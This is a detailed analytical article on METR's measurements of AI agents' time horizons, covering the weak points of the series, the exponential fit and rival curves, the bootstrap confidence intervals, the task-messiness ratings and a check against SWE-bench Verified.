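METR's contractors also read every run on groups of tasks where newer models had improved most, and the transcripts support the same general picture. In one debugging task, the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo put a stray backslash in a Python file, tried many times to fix the error and gave up. On the same task, the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet put code in the wrong place and made several bad edits, then recovered by rewriting the whole file. Basic tool use had improved too. GPT-3 could not follow the required command format even after a reminder.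 GPT-4o sometimes wrote a script by issuing a separate command for every line, while o1-preview edited files without trouble.

Recovering from mistakes matters more on long tasks because there are more chances to make one. A model that got stuck less often could therefore have a considerably longer time horizon even if its individual steps were no better. Kwa and colleagues named reliability and the ability to adapt to mistakes as main causes of the growth in time horizons, along with better reasoning and tool use.

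Agents still tended to assume they knew how to do a task and to look for information only after failing. When told that a local file explained how to use an interface, they typically guessed at the commands first and opened the file when they got an error. In a security task with a file in an unknown text encoding, even the best models tried one encoding after another, and none ran the standard command that would have identified it.

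### Where the series is weakest

The earliest horizons in the series have the least evidence behind them. GPT-2 can't read enough text at once to work with METR's scaffold, so Kwa and colleagues did not run it on the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks and entered a zero for each one. This assumption is safe, because GPT-3 was far more capable and also scored zero, and removing the zeros had a negligible effect. But GPT-2's horizon therefore depends on 66 very short tasks.

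GPT-2 could also get some of those tasks right by luck. Three of SWAA's five families are multiple-choice, with a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly, and the logistic formula doesn't account for guessing. GPT-2 got 40% of SWAA right, so guesses could account for a good part of its score. Its true horizon would then be shorter than 2 seconds, and growth since 2019 would be faster than METR reported. But in a straight-line fit to the horizons in the table, halving GPT-2's horizon raises the number of doublings per year by only about 6%. Kwa and colleagues said that guessing affected only GPT-2 and GPT-3 and did not meaningfully change their results.

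OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so METR tested davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI advertised as equivalent, and plotted them at the originals' release dates. OpenAI released davinci-002 in August 2023, more than three years after GPT-3. If davinci-002 is better than GPT-3, the 2020 horizon is too long, which again makes growth look too slow. Halving GPT-3's horizon in the same fit raises the estimated growth rate by about 4%, and halving GPT-3.5's raises it by about 2%. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set of tasks but did not re-estimate the horizons of the three oldest models, so any errors in them remain.

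A different problem affects the middle of the series. Kwa and colleagues called the logistic fit "fairly good", but noted that success drops abruptly at about one minute, where SWAA ends and HCAST begins. In the revised paper, the original GPT-4 succeeds on 98% of SWAA and 23% of HCAST. Some drop is natural because HCAST tasks are longer, but they also require the model to operate a computer instead of answering a question, and their human times come from contractors and include reading the instructions. A minute of human time on HCAST may therefore represent a different difficulty from a minute on SWAA.

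The largest jump between neighbouring models in the table, from 36 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 5.4 minutes for GPT-4, crosses this boundary. Part of that ninefold increase could come from the change in tasks, so models may have improved less than ninefold between 2022 and 2023.

METR also spent two to three engineer-weeks each on getting good results from o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but made at most minor changes for the other models. Kwa and colleagues warned that such work can make a very large difference, and described their results as a reasonable lower bound on what the models could do. Since both models came out in the second half of the series, the extra work could make the trend too steep, the opposite effect from the errors in the early horizons.

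The special treatment probably had little effect on the doubling estimate for 2019 to 2025. If it had doubled o1's horizon, correcting for that would lower the fitted growth rate by only about 2%, and the same correction to Claude 3.5 Sonnet would matter even less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has the longest horizon in the series, got no such treatment. More work on it might have lengthened its horizon and made the trend steeper.

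## The fitted line: slope, R² and competing curves

To get a growth rate from these horizons, METR plotted them on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates and fitted a straight line. The equation that Kwa and colleagues used is

log h = α + βd,

where h is a model's 50% time horizon, d is its release date in days, α sets the height of the line and β sets its slope. They used ordinary least squares, which chooses the line with the smallest total of squared vertical distances to the points. Because the distances are logarithmic, a horizon twice as long as the line predicts counts as much as one half as long, whether the horizon is in seconds or hours.

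The horizon doubles whenever βd rises by ln 2, so the doubling time is

D = ln 2/β.

In the original paper, the doubling time D is 212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249. The slope is then about 0.0033, or growth of about a third of one percent a day. Over a year, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(365/212), or about 3.3.

The earlier steps do not bias the points towards a straight line. METR estimates each model's horizon from that model's passes and failures, and does not use release dates until it plots the horizons. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) criticizes how METR estimates the horizons, but describes the exponential growth as entirely empirical and does not dispute it.

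### Which models are on the line

The original paper gives the number of frontier models as 13 in its introduction and 11 in its conclusion and appendix. The revised paper gives 12 in most places and 11 in its conclusion. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), which takes its labels from METR's data, supports the count of 11 because it lists 11 frontier models released by February 2025. Its list matches the table above except that it omits the January 2024 version of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, all of which had shorter horizons than a GPT-4 version already on the market.

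This list has six models from 2024 and 2025, the same number that Kwa and colleagues gave for those years. (They also counted Claude 3 Opus among the 11 at one point, which looks like a slip.)

The choice of models makes little difference to the slope. A line through the 11 horizons in the table gives a doubling time of 209 days, close to METR's 212, and a line through all 14 gives 215. But using only models that set a record makes progress look smoother, because models that fall short of their predecessors are left out. The R² is 0.98 with the 11 models and 0.96 with all 14.

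### Adding o3

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, a month after METR published its estimate. Kwa and colleagues measured o3's horizon at about 110 minutes for the revised paper and refitted the line, which shortened the estimated doubling time to 207 days.

The line through the 11 earlier models predicts a horizon of about 49 minutes for o3's release date, less than half of what METR measured. Part of o3's advantage came from the longest tasks, the eight-hour RE-Bench problems, where it succeeded in 40% of its attempts, compared with 4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

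Kwa and colleagues reported that o3 was above the long-run trend with p = 0.006. If o3 followed that trend, a result this far above it would occur about once in 170 times. They took this as a sign that progress might have sped up in 2024 and early 2025.

The p-value for o3 depends on what counts as chance variation. The earlier models typically fall about half a doubling from the line fitted to them, while o3 falls 1.2 doublings from it. A standard regression test based on that scatter gives a p-value of about 0.06, which is suggestive but much weaker evidence than 0.006. Neither p-value shows whether o3 is an unusually good model or the start of a faster trend.

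### What the R² shows

Kwa and colleagues reported an R² of at least 0.96 for the line, with the exact value depending on the data and method. Release date therefore accounts for at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon.

The horizons span almost 11 doublings. The fitted line typically misses by half a doubling, meaning the actual horizon is about 1.4 times longer or shorter than predicted. That is a sizeable error for a single model but small compared with 11 doublings, so R² is close to 1. The high R² is good evidence that the horizon grew by a roughly constant factor per year over the six years, rather than by a constant number of minutes.

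The line's close fit is poor evidence that the growth factor stayed the same throughout. Suppose the horizon had doubled exactly every eight months until the end of 2023 and exactly every four months after that. A straight line fitted to this imaginary series at the release dates of METR's 11 models has an R² of 0.98 and a doubling time of 210 days, both almost identical to the figures for the real data.

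The line fits the imaginary series so well partly because of when the models came out. Only three of the 11 date from the four years before GPT-4, and the other eight came out within two years. Points far from the average date influence a slope most, and GPT-2 and GPT-3 contribute two-thirds of the total squared distance from that average. The 212-day doubling time therefore largely reflects the difference between two old models and a cluster of recent ones, and provides little information about whether the pace changed within the cluster.

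The trend in the real data may bend upwards. GPT-2 and GPT-3 are slightly above the fitted line, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are well below it, and o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are above it again. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon is 59 minutes, while the line predicts 41. An upward bend would produce this pattern, but so could chance with so few models, and the original GPT-4 doesn't fit the pattern because it is above the line in the middle of the series. Kwa and colleagues did not test for a bend, but they recommended that future work use change-point analysis, which looks for a date when the slope changes.

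Equal steps on the chart may not be equal steps in ability, so even a perfectly straight line would not show that the models improved steadily. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult tasks of different lengths are for AI and found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, a range that contains six of the 11 horizons on METR's line. If they are right, going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The doubling time still correctly describes how the horizons grew.

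### Other curves

METR also tried a linear curve and a hyperbolic one, and both fitted poorly.

A linear curve fits poorly. Constant growth from 2 seconds in February 2019 to 59 minutes in February 2025 would have added about ten minutes a year. That would put GPT-4's horizon at 40 minutes in March 2023, but METR measured 5.4 minutes.

A hyperbolic curve grows ever faster and becomes infinite at a definite date T. Its simplest form is

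h = C/(T − t),

where t is time and C is a constant. If this curve passes through the horizons of GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it puts GPT-4 at 6 seconds and becomes infinite about a day after the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It stays far too low for years and then shoots up.

These failures do not rule out every curve steeper than an exponential. *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR*, a forum post, applies the more flexible form h = C/(T − t)^q to horizons up to GPT-5's. With the extra parameter q, the curve can look almost exactly like an exponential over six years if T is far enough away. METR's poor hyperbolic fit is therefore evidence against a simple hyperbola but has little bearing on the flexible version.

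Kwa and colleagues considered a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, but decided against fitting it. A double exponential includes the ordinary exponential as a special case, so it can never fit the data worse. With only 11 models and an R² already at 0.96, they expected the extra flexibility to capture noise. This is a good reason to prefer the simpler curve for prediction, but it is not evidence against acceleration, because they did not compare the two.

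There is also a theoretical argument that growth must eventually be faster than exponential. A system that could do everything human experts can, with a success rate of at least 50%, would have an infinite 50% horizon, because its success rate would not fall below 50% at any task length. An exponential curve never becomes infinite, so if anyone builds such a system, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) accepts the argument but notes that there is little data on what form this growth would take. It also does not address whether the faster growth had begun by 2025. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* concludes that faster-than-exponential growth was not yet well supported for METR's own measure.

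#### Could growth be levelling off?

Many technologies follow an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid), growing rapidly and then levelling off. Kwa and colleagues did not fit one because the early part of an S-curve is nearly indistinguishable from an exponential. They argued that, without some sign of slowing, it is essentially impossible to predict when growth will plateau. METR later added that tiny differences in the data could drastically change the fitted ceiling.

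Ge and colleagues fitted one anyway in February 2026, using 15 frontier models up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. Their curve has its inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow down, on 6 June 2025. They concluded that a plateau was about as well supported as continued exponential growth, and that data alone could not rule out either. (They also wrote that METR had fitted an S-curve and found an inflection point far in the future. The appendix they cite only gives METR's reasons for not fitting one.)

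Ge and colleagues' S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But they measured the error in minutes, so the score depends almost entirely on the models with the longest horizons. An error of five minutes hardly matters for GPT-5 but is 150 times GPT-2's measured horizon. METR's line minimizes error on the logarithmic scale, where missing GPT-2's horizon by a factor of 150 would be a very large error. The S-curve also has an extra parameter, and Ge and colleagues scored it on the same data they had fitted it to. They acknowledged that the two scores were not directly comparable.

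The S-curve forecast has since failed. An S-curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. METR's longest horizons around June 2025 were 1 hour 50 minutes for o3 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, which implies a ceiling of roughly four hours. By March 2026, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, using a larger set of tasks.

Ge and colleagues' broader argument does not depend on that date. They proposed that a model's horizon is the product of two abilities, one from basic training and one from later training in step-by-step reasoning, and that each follows its own S-curve. They proved that a product of staggered S-curves can grow roughly exponentially as long as new ones keep arriving, then flatten after the last. If this is right, the straight line since 2019 reflects a run of separate breakthroughs and does not guarantee another. This explanation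 is hard to test against the data because it predicts the same straight line until the breakthroughs stop.

Another forum post, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four shapes to METR's more recent results, ranging from accelerating growth to growth with a ceiling. All four fit about equally well, so the choice between them depended on prior beliefs. For 2019 to early 2025, an exponential is the simplest curve that fits well, which justifies using it to summarize the period, but extending it into the future requires separate justification.

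### Cutting the data differently

Kwa and colleagues fitted the line again to other versions of their data. The table gives the doubling time for each.

| Data used | Original paper | Revised paper, with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models since 2019, 50% horizon | 212 days | 207 days |
| Frontier models since 2019, 80% horizon | 213 days | 204 days |
| Models from 2023 on, without SWAA | 191 days | 172 days |
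| Models from 2024 only | 104 days | 143 days |

#### Predicting the past

The best check on the trend was retrodiction, which means testing it against earlier data. METR first measured nine models from 2023 and 2024 using only HCAST and RE-Bench. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet added, their horizons doubled about every six months. After the SWAA tasks made it possible to measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, METR checked whether the recent trend, extended backwards, matched their horizons.

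In the original paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a horizon of 59 minutes. Counting back from there at one doubling every 191 days gives GPT-2 a horizon of 1.2 seconds, close to the 2 seconds METR measured. At one doubling every 104 days, the rate for 2024 alone, GPT-2's horizon would have been under two thousandths of a second, so that rate cannot have held since 2019. The faster rate in 2024 was either noise or a real change of pace.

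This check uses new evidence, because the older models' horizons depend on the separately written and timed SWAA tasks. But the recent trend had very wide error bars, so a fairly broad range of results would have counted as a match.

The 191-day and 212-day estimates are also less independent than they look, because both fits include the models from 2023 onwards. A cleaner comparison fits a line to only the three oldest models, which gives a doubling time of about 273 days, or nine months. That figure is fragile, since doubling GPT-3.5's poorly measured horizon would reduce it to 218 days. The early data are compatible with METR's seven-month estimate but do not confirm it precisely.

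In the revised paper, which includes o3, the recent trend has a doubling time of 172 days, about 20% faster than the long-run trend, compared with 11% in the original paper. Kwa and colleagues originally wrote that the recent trend predicted the older one well. In the revision, they wrote that the recent trend might be faster, though still within the margin of error.

#### The models of 2024

The doubling rate estimated from the 2024 models is the fastest and the least reliable. The original paper gives the doubling time as about three months in one place and 104 days in another. The revised paper keeps the three-month figure but changes 104 days to 143, or nearly five months. In July 2025, METR wrote that the pace may have accelerated to a doubling every four months.

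Small choices about which models to include can produce differences of this size. A line through all eight 2024 models in the earlier table gives a doubling time of 105 days, close to the original figure. Three of the eight did not set a record. They came out early in the year with horizons of 5 to 7 minutes, so including them lowers the start of the line and makes it steeper. The six record-setting models from 2024 and early 2025 give 118 days, and dropping GPT-4o raises this to 140.

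All these figures are well below 212 days, which suggests faster growth in 2024. But they come from the same few models, so their agreement adds little evidence. Kwa and colleagues said they could not tell whether the speed-up was noise. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* later used METR's horizons as one of four measures and found a clear acceleration in several of them around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024.

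#### The 80% horizon and continuous scoring

The 80% horizon doubled every 213 days, almost exactly as often as the 50% horizon. This match is weak confirmation of the trend because both horizons come from the same runs and fitted curves. It shows only that the steepness of those curves changed little from older models to newer ones.

How the 80% trend compares with the 50% trend depends on how METR fits the curves. In March 2026, METR tried fitting every model's curve with the same steepness, and this fit predicted results on unseen tasks better than the standard one. With a shared steepness, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so the two doubling times must be identical. The 80% trend therefore should not count as a second measurement of the pace.

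METR has used the similarity to argue that horizons at higher success rates probably grow at a similar pace. An assumption about the shape of the curve produces much of the similarity, which weakens the argument.

Continuous scoring also reuses the same runs, and it probably has a modest effect on the slope. It roughly doubles Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon, and doubling only that horizon shortens the doubling time in the 11-model fit from 209 days to 204. The newest models were still above the long-run trend under continuous scoring, so pass-or-fail scoring did not create the apparent speed-up. Kwa and colleagues also left out RE-Bench and replaced release dates with estimated training dates in other checks, and they described the results as largely robust. These checks test whether the results depend on the choice of method, but an error in the tasks or the human times would affect all of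 them.

### Messier tasks

METR's tasks are tidier than most real work. They have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and a mistake seldom ruins the whole attempt. If models had improved only on tidy tasks, the seven-month doubling time would be little evidence of progress on messier work.

To test this, two METR contractors and a researcher rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors. Each factor is either present or absent, and a task's score is the number present. One factor is whether the task comes from real life without simplification. The others fall roughly into four groups:

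- **Mistakes and resources:** the task limits a resource that the agent can't replace, is hard to reset, or makes an irreversible mistake likely.
- **The surroundings:** conditions change by themselves, the agent can't easily tell what its own actions caused, an opponent exploits its weaknesses, or it must coordinate several things in real time.
- **Scoring:** a program can't do all of it, the instructions leave requirements unstated or the scoring unclear, or the agent has no ready way to check its answer.
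- **Unusual demands:** the agent must modify its own tools, improve its own general abilities, seek out information it could not already know, or deal with a novel constraint.

The average score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Each additional point of messiness lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points compared with what the task's length predicted. The messiness score explained a quarter of the variation in success that length did not. Two of the hardest tasks for their length required the agent to work out a hidden function when every test of it was costly.

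Kwa and colleagues divided the tasks into a messier half and a cleaner half and found similar rates of improvement in both. On tasks of under an hour, success rates in each half rose by about 40 percentage points between the start of 2023 and spring 2025. They found no plateau in the messier half. In the announcement, they reported similar but noisier trends for other subsets, including tasks grouped by length.

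Comparing success rates on the messier and cleaner halves of the tasks is a useful check on whether the cleanest tasks were driving the trend. The comparison uses the same models and runs and doesn't measure horizons, so it is not a second estimate of the doubling time. It starts in 2023 because GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 failed every task in the messier half. It is further limited because few of the short tasks were messy.

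The raters also knew what current models found difficult, and METR chose the factors partly on that basis. This probably exaggerates how much messiness lowers success, and the factors may be less relevant to much older or newer models. The bigger limitation is that even the "messier" half consists of tasks that are tidy compared with writing a research paper. Similar progress in both halves therefore doesn't show how quickly models were improving at work with a messiness score of 9 or more.

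## The bootstrap confidence interval

The estimate of 212 days comes from one set of tasks and one set of runs. If METR had written different tasks, or run the models again on the same ones, the horizons and the trend line fitted to them would have been different. To show how much the estimate could vary, Kwa and colleagues gave a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. Their revised paper, which includes o3, estimates 207 days, with an interval of 166 to 240.

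If the horizon doubles every 171 days, it grows about 4.4-fold in a year, and if it doubles every 249 days, it grows about 2.8-fold. (The revised interval gives 4.6 and 2.9.) Compounded over the six years between GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the faster rate multiplies the horizon by about 7,500 and the slower one by about 460.

### How bootstrapping works

Bootstrapping is a statistical method that estimates how much a result depends on its data by reusing that data. The direct alternative, repeating the whole study many times with new tasks, was impractical for METR. Suppose a researcher times 20 commuters and finds an average journey of 30 minutes. The researcher draws 20 times from the list of journeys, putting each one back before the next draw, so some journeys appear two or three times and others not at all. The new list has a slightly different average. After the researcher has made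 thousands of such lists, the spread of their averages indicates how much the result would have varied with other commuters. The method assumes that the sample resembles the population it came from.

Resampling METR's runs as one long list would make the estimate look far too certain. Suppose a model always passes half of 20 similar tasks and always fails the other half. Eight runs per task give 160 results, and if all 160 were independent, the standard error of the success rate would be 4 percentage points. But repeating a run adds no information here, so there are only 20 independent results and the standard error is 11 points.

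METR therefore used a hierarchical bootstrap, which draws task families with replacement, then tasks within each of those families, then runs of each of those tasks. If the crossword family is missing from a sample, all its tasks and runs are missing too.

For each of 10,000 samples, METR recalculates the task weights, refits every model's logistic curve and fits a new line to the resulting horizons. The 95% interval is the range left after discarding the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the 10,000 doubling times. Reproducing METR's whole analysis takes roughly 300,000 logistic fits, most of them for these intervals, which is one reason METR has kept to a simple curve.

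### One draw, worked through

A simplified example uses a suite of three task families, each with an easier task and a harder one. Every task takes people an hour, all tasks have equal weight, and the slope β is 1, so a model's horizon is 60 minutes times the ratio of its passes to its failures. Two models, released 400 days apart, each attempt every task five times.

| Task | Newer model's passes | Older model's passes | Copies in the draw |
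|---|---|---|---|
| Crossword, easier | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Crossword, harder | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Debugging, easier | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Debugging, harder | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Data conversion, easier | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Data conversion, harder | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the original data, the newer model passes 15 of its 30 runs and has a horizon of 60 minutes. The older one passes 6 of 30 and has a horizon of 15 minutes. The horizon grew fourfold in 400 days, which is two doublings, so the doubling time is 200 days.

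The bootstrap first draws three families with replacement, for example debugging once, data conversion twice and crosswords not at all. It then draws two tasks for each family drawn, again with replacement. Debugging gives both of its tasks. The first draw of data conversion gives the easier task twice, and the second gives both tasks. On these six tasks, the newer model had 11 passes and the older one had 2. Drawing five runs for each task changes those totals again, perhaps to 10 and 3.

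The newer model's horizon is now 60 × 10/20, or 30 minutes, and the older one's is 60 × 3/27, or just under 7 minutes. Both have fallen by about half, because the draw left out the crosswords, which both models did best on. But the newer horizon is 4.5 times the older one, so the doubling time has fallen only from 200 days to 184.

### How uncertain each horizon is

The same 10,000 samples give a confidence interval for each model's time horizon. METR published these figures for the original suite in January 2026, after small revisions to the data.

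| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5.4 minutes | 2.5 to 10.3 minutes |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 4.0 to 16.1 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 28 to 94 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 48 to 165 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 68 to 281 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 110 to 1,268 minutes |

Most of these horizons could be wrong by a factor of about two in either direction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's interval lies entirely above those of the two GPT-4 versions but overlaps heavily with o3's.

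Most of the interval's width comes from the choice of tasks. When METR moved to new testing software, it reran five models on the original tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon went from 56 minutes to 59. GPT-4o's changed most, from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, and all five new horizons were well within the old intervals. The new software may have caused some of these changes. Redrawing the runs adds little width, partly because a model gets the same result every time on many tasks, as GPT-5 does near its horizon.

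The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is much wider, extending to 21 hours. The suite had so few very long tasks that a handful of them could greatly change the estimate for a model this strong. In the January 2026 note on limitations, one of the paper's main authors said they had "no idea" whether the model's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. With the enlarged suite, the top of the interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

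The enlarged suite solved the problem only briefly. About 15% of its tasks are public, and in March 2026 METR recalculated the horizons without them, in case models had trained on them. Most horizons changed by 10% or less, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to about 7. Nearly all of that drop came from a few RE-Bench problems on which the model had done very well. Its developer, Anthropic, said it had not trained on the public tasks.

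### Errors that models share

Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the slope than in any single horizon, because the errors in the horizons are correlated. Tasks that take people the same time vary widely in difficulty for AI, so a sample with many hard tasks lowers every model's estimated horizon. If it lowers them all by the same factor, the trend line on a log scale moves down but its slope stays the same.

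Models' success rates on individual tasks are moderately correlated. The average correlation is 0.73, but much of that arises because every model does worse on long tasks, and allowing for length reduces it to 0.40. The January 2026 note claimed only that comparisons between models are "a bit" more precise than the models' separate horizon estimates. It advised readers not to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

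This explanation doesn't work well for the six-year trend, because the early and late models' horizons depend on different tasks. GPT-2 and GPT-3 score zero on the longer tasks, so their horizons depend on SWAA, which has only five task families. Every model since GPT-4 passes the SWAA tasks almost perfectly. A bootstrap sample with harder long tasks therefore lowers the recent models' horizons without changing the early ones, which makes the slope shallower.

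In a straight-line fit to the 11 frontier models, halving all eight horizons from GPT-4 onwards lengthens the doubling time from 209 days to 238, and doubling them shortens it to 187. Errors shared by the recent models could therefore account for much of the published interval of 171 to 249 days.

The six-year slope is fairly precise mainly because it covers almost 11 doublings, so even a twofold error at one end changes it little. Shared errors largely cancel in a trend fitted only to recent models, but that trend covers fewer doublings, and its interval is wider. In METR's January 2026 data for the original suite, the doubling time since 2019 is 196 days, with an interval of 162 to 223 (about 16% either way). Since 2023 it is 165 days, with an interval of 129 to 211 (roughly 25% either way).

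(METR's March 2026 note describes the bootstrap as done "independently for each LLM". If METR drew different tasks for each model, the samples would not reproduce shared errors at all. The phrase may only mean that each model gets its own curve.)

### What the interval leaves out

#### The models

Every bootstrap sample contains the same 11 models, so METR's interval doesn't account for how the trend line would have differed if OpenAI or Anthropic had released slightly different ones. The usual formula for a regression line, which is based on how far the models scatter around the line, gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Its interval is about 190 to 233 days, or roughly 10% either way. Combining that with METR's 19%, as if the two were independent, gives about 21%. The omission is therefore small for the six-year trend but serious for the 2024 estimate, which depends heavily on which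 few models are included.

#### The human times

The bootstrap treats each task's length as exact, even when it is a researcher's estimate. In the original suite, people had timed only 6 of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more. Random errors in the lengths have little effect on the slope. When ErnestScribbler (2026) included uncertainty about the human times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, doubling times changed by less than 10%, while the intervals for single horizons became 14% wider. But if METR had rated all the long tasks too short, all 10,000 samples would contain the same error.

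#### The method

The bootstrap confidence interval does not account for mistakes in the analysis. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected the penalty on steep slopes in its logistic fits, which had been making every curve too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. Resampling could not have revealed the mistake, because METR used the same faulty fit on every sample.

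METR also tried other reasonable curves in place of the logistic one. For Claude Opus 4.6, the model most sensitive to the choice of curve, the longest horizon was about 1.5 times the shortest. The alternative estimates generally fell within the published intervals, but the intervals are so wide that this is a weak test.

#### The kind of task

The bootstrap resamples only tasks already in the suite. METR's description of its interval as the range to expect from "an entirely new set of tasks" therefore holds only if the new tasks are of the same general kind.

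The January 2026 update provides a partial test. METR removed 15 tasks, added 73 and revised 53, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, only just inside the old interval of 129 to 211. About two-thirds of the tasks in the new suite came from the old one, so the estimate should have moved much less than it would have with entirely new tasks. METR concluded that the new tasks probably had a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The two fits also used slightly different sets of models. If changing part of a software suite can move the estimate this far, the interval is a poor guide to how fast models were improving at work unlike METR's tasks.

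### The sensitivity analysis

Kwa and colleagues examined some of these omissions in a separate analysis, which estimated when the trend would reach a horizon of one month of work (167 hours) rather than the doubling time. That horizon is about eight doublings beyond o1's 39 minutes, so the date depends much more on the slope of the line than on its level. They calculated that a doubling time twice as long would delay the date by 4.8 years, while halving the horizons would delay it by only about seven months.

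For each source of error, the researchers made 10,000 random changes to the data and recorded how far the date moved. They redrew the tasks, runs and models separately, and included the random changes to task lengths described earlier. They also tried ten combinations of settings, with and without the family weighting and with different penalties on steep slopes.

Resampling the tasks and runs contributed most of the uncertainty. With all sources combined, the middle 80% of the dates covered about two years. In a March 2026 note, METR named the choice of tasks as the main source of uncertainty in its results.

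This is good evidence that the estimate does not depend on small details of the method. It is weaker evidence about larger errors, because the analysis could include only errors that METR knew how to simulate. It did not include a bias affecting all long tasks, and all ten combinations of settings used the same logistic curve. Kwa and colleagues acknowledged that systematic biases and other methods might matter more than anything they had varied. They also wrote that most of their uncertainty was about whether the results applied to real work and whether the trend would change, neither of which the analysis included.

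### Why it is not a forecast

The interval suggests that if METR had built another task suite in the same way and run the same models on it, the average doubling time for 2019 to early 2025 would probably have been between about five and a half and eight months. An average doubling time as long as a year or as short as three months is therefore very unlikely for tasks of this kind.

The 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days is for the average doubling time over six years, so it does not mean that the next doubling had a 95% chance of falling in that range. Every bootstrap sample contains the same release dates and is fitted with a straight line, so the interval does not account for a change of pace. The estimate of 104 days for 2024 is well outside the interval, but both could be right because they cover different periods. Even at a steady pace, new models would not fall exactly on the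 line, since earlier ones typically missed it by half a doubling.

METR's stated uncertainty was wider than the interval. The interval corresponds to between 1.5 and 2.1 doublings a year, but in its March 2025 announcement METR was fairly confident only of a range of one to four. METR's later estimate for the period since 2023, which uses the enlarged suite, has an interval of 107 to 161 days, which does not overlap with the original one.

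## The check on SWE-bench Verified and other tasks outside the suite

The bootstrap gives no information about other kinds of task, so METR also checked tasks outside its suite. It calculated horizons on SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of software problems, and ran three models on issues from its own code. In July 2025 it extended the comparison to other fields.

Tasks outside METR's suite can give a different horizon length for a given model, or a different rate of growth in horizons across models. Only evidence about the growth rate can test the seven-month estimate, and much of the outside evidence is about horizon length.

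### How the benchmark works

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a screened version of a benchmark from the year before, in August 2024. It consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each began as a real report of a bug or missing feature that a human programmer later resolved. The model gets the report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the report.

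A program then runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is solved. The second passes on the old code and should still pass, which catches fixes that break something else. The model succeeds only if every test passes.

According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 software developers screened the problems, with three reviewing each one. They rejected problems with unclear descriptions or unfair tests. They also chose from four time ranges to estimate how long each fix would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR needed these estimates to calculate time horizons on the benchmark.

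*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that annotators estimated about 90% of the benchmark's tasks would take less than an hour, and that nearly half of the tasks come from a single project, the web framework Django.

METR's method needs a single length for each task, so Kwa and colleagues took the geometric mean of the two ends of each range. For example, "15 minutes to 1 hour" became √(15 × 60), or 30 minutes. They capped the longest range at 16 hours. Their value of 3.9 minutes for the shortest range implies a lower limit of one minute, since √(1 × 15) is about 3.9.

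| Annotators' estimate | Share of the 500 tasks | Length METR used | Average time of METR's baseliners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 3.9 minutes | 32.9 minutes (4 tasks) |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 30 minutes | not timed |
| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 2 hours | 131.6 minutes (2 tasks) |
| Over 4 hours | 3 tasks | 8 hours | not timed |

### Six of the eleven models

METR did not run any models for this check. It took each model's result on each task from the public repository of SWE-bench results, and used six of its 11 frontier models. The subset was therefore of models. Kwa and colleagues do not mention leaving out any of the 500 tasks. (They timed people on only six tasks, but used those times to check the annotators' estimates, not to calculate horizons.)

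They then fitted a logistic curve for each model as before. Each software project counted as a task family, which reduced the influence of Django.

| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.56 minutes | 1.18 minutes | 7.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.42 minutes | 0.83 minutes | 7.8 |
| GPT-4o | 9.17 minutes | 5.96 minutes | 1.5 |
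| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 18.22 minutes | 5.91 minutes | 3.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 28.98 minutes | 16.88 minutes | 1.7 |
| o1 | 39.21 minutes | 51.21 minutes | 0.8 |

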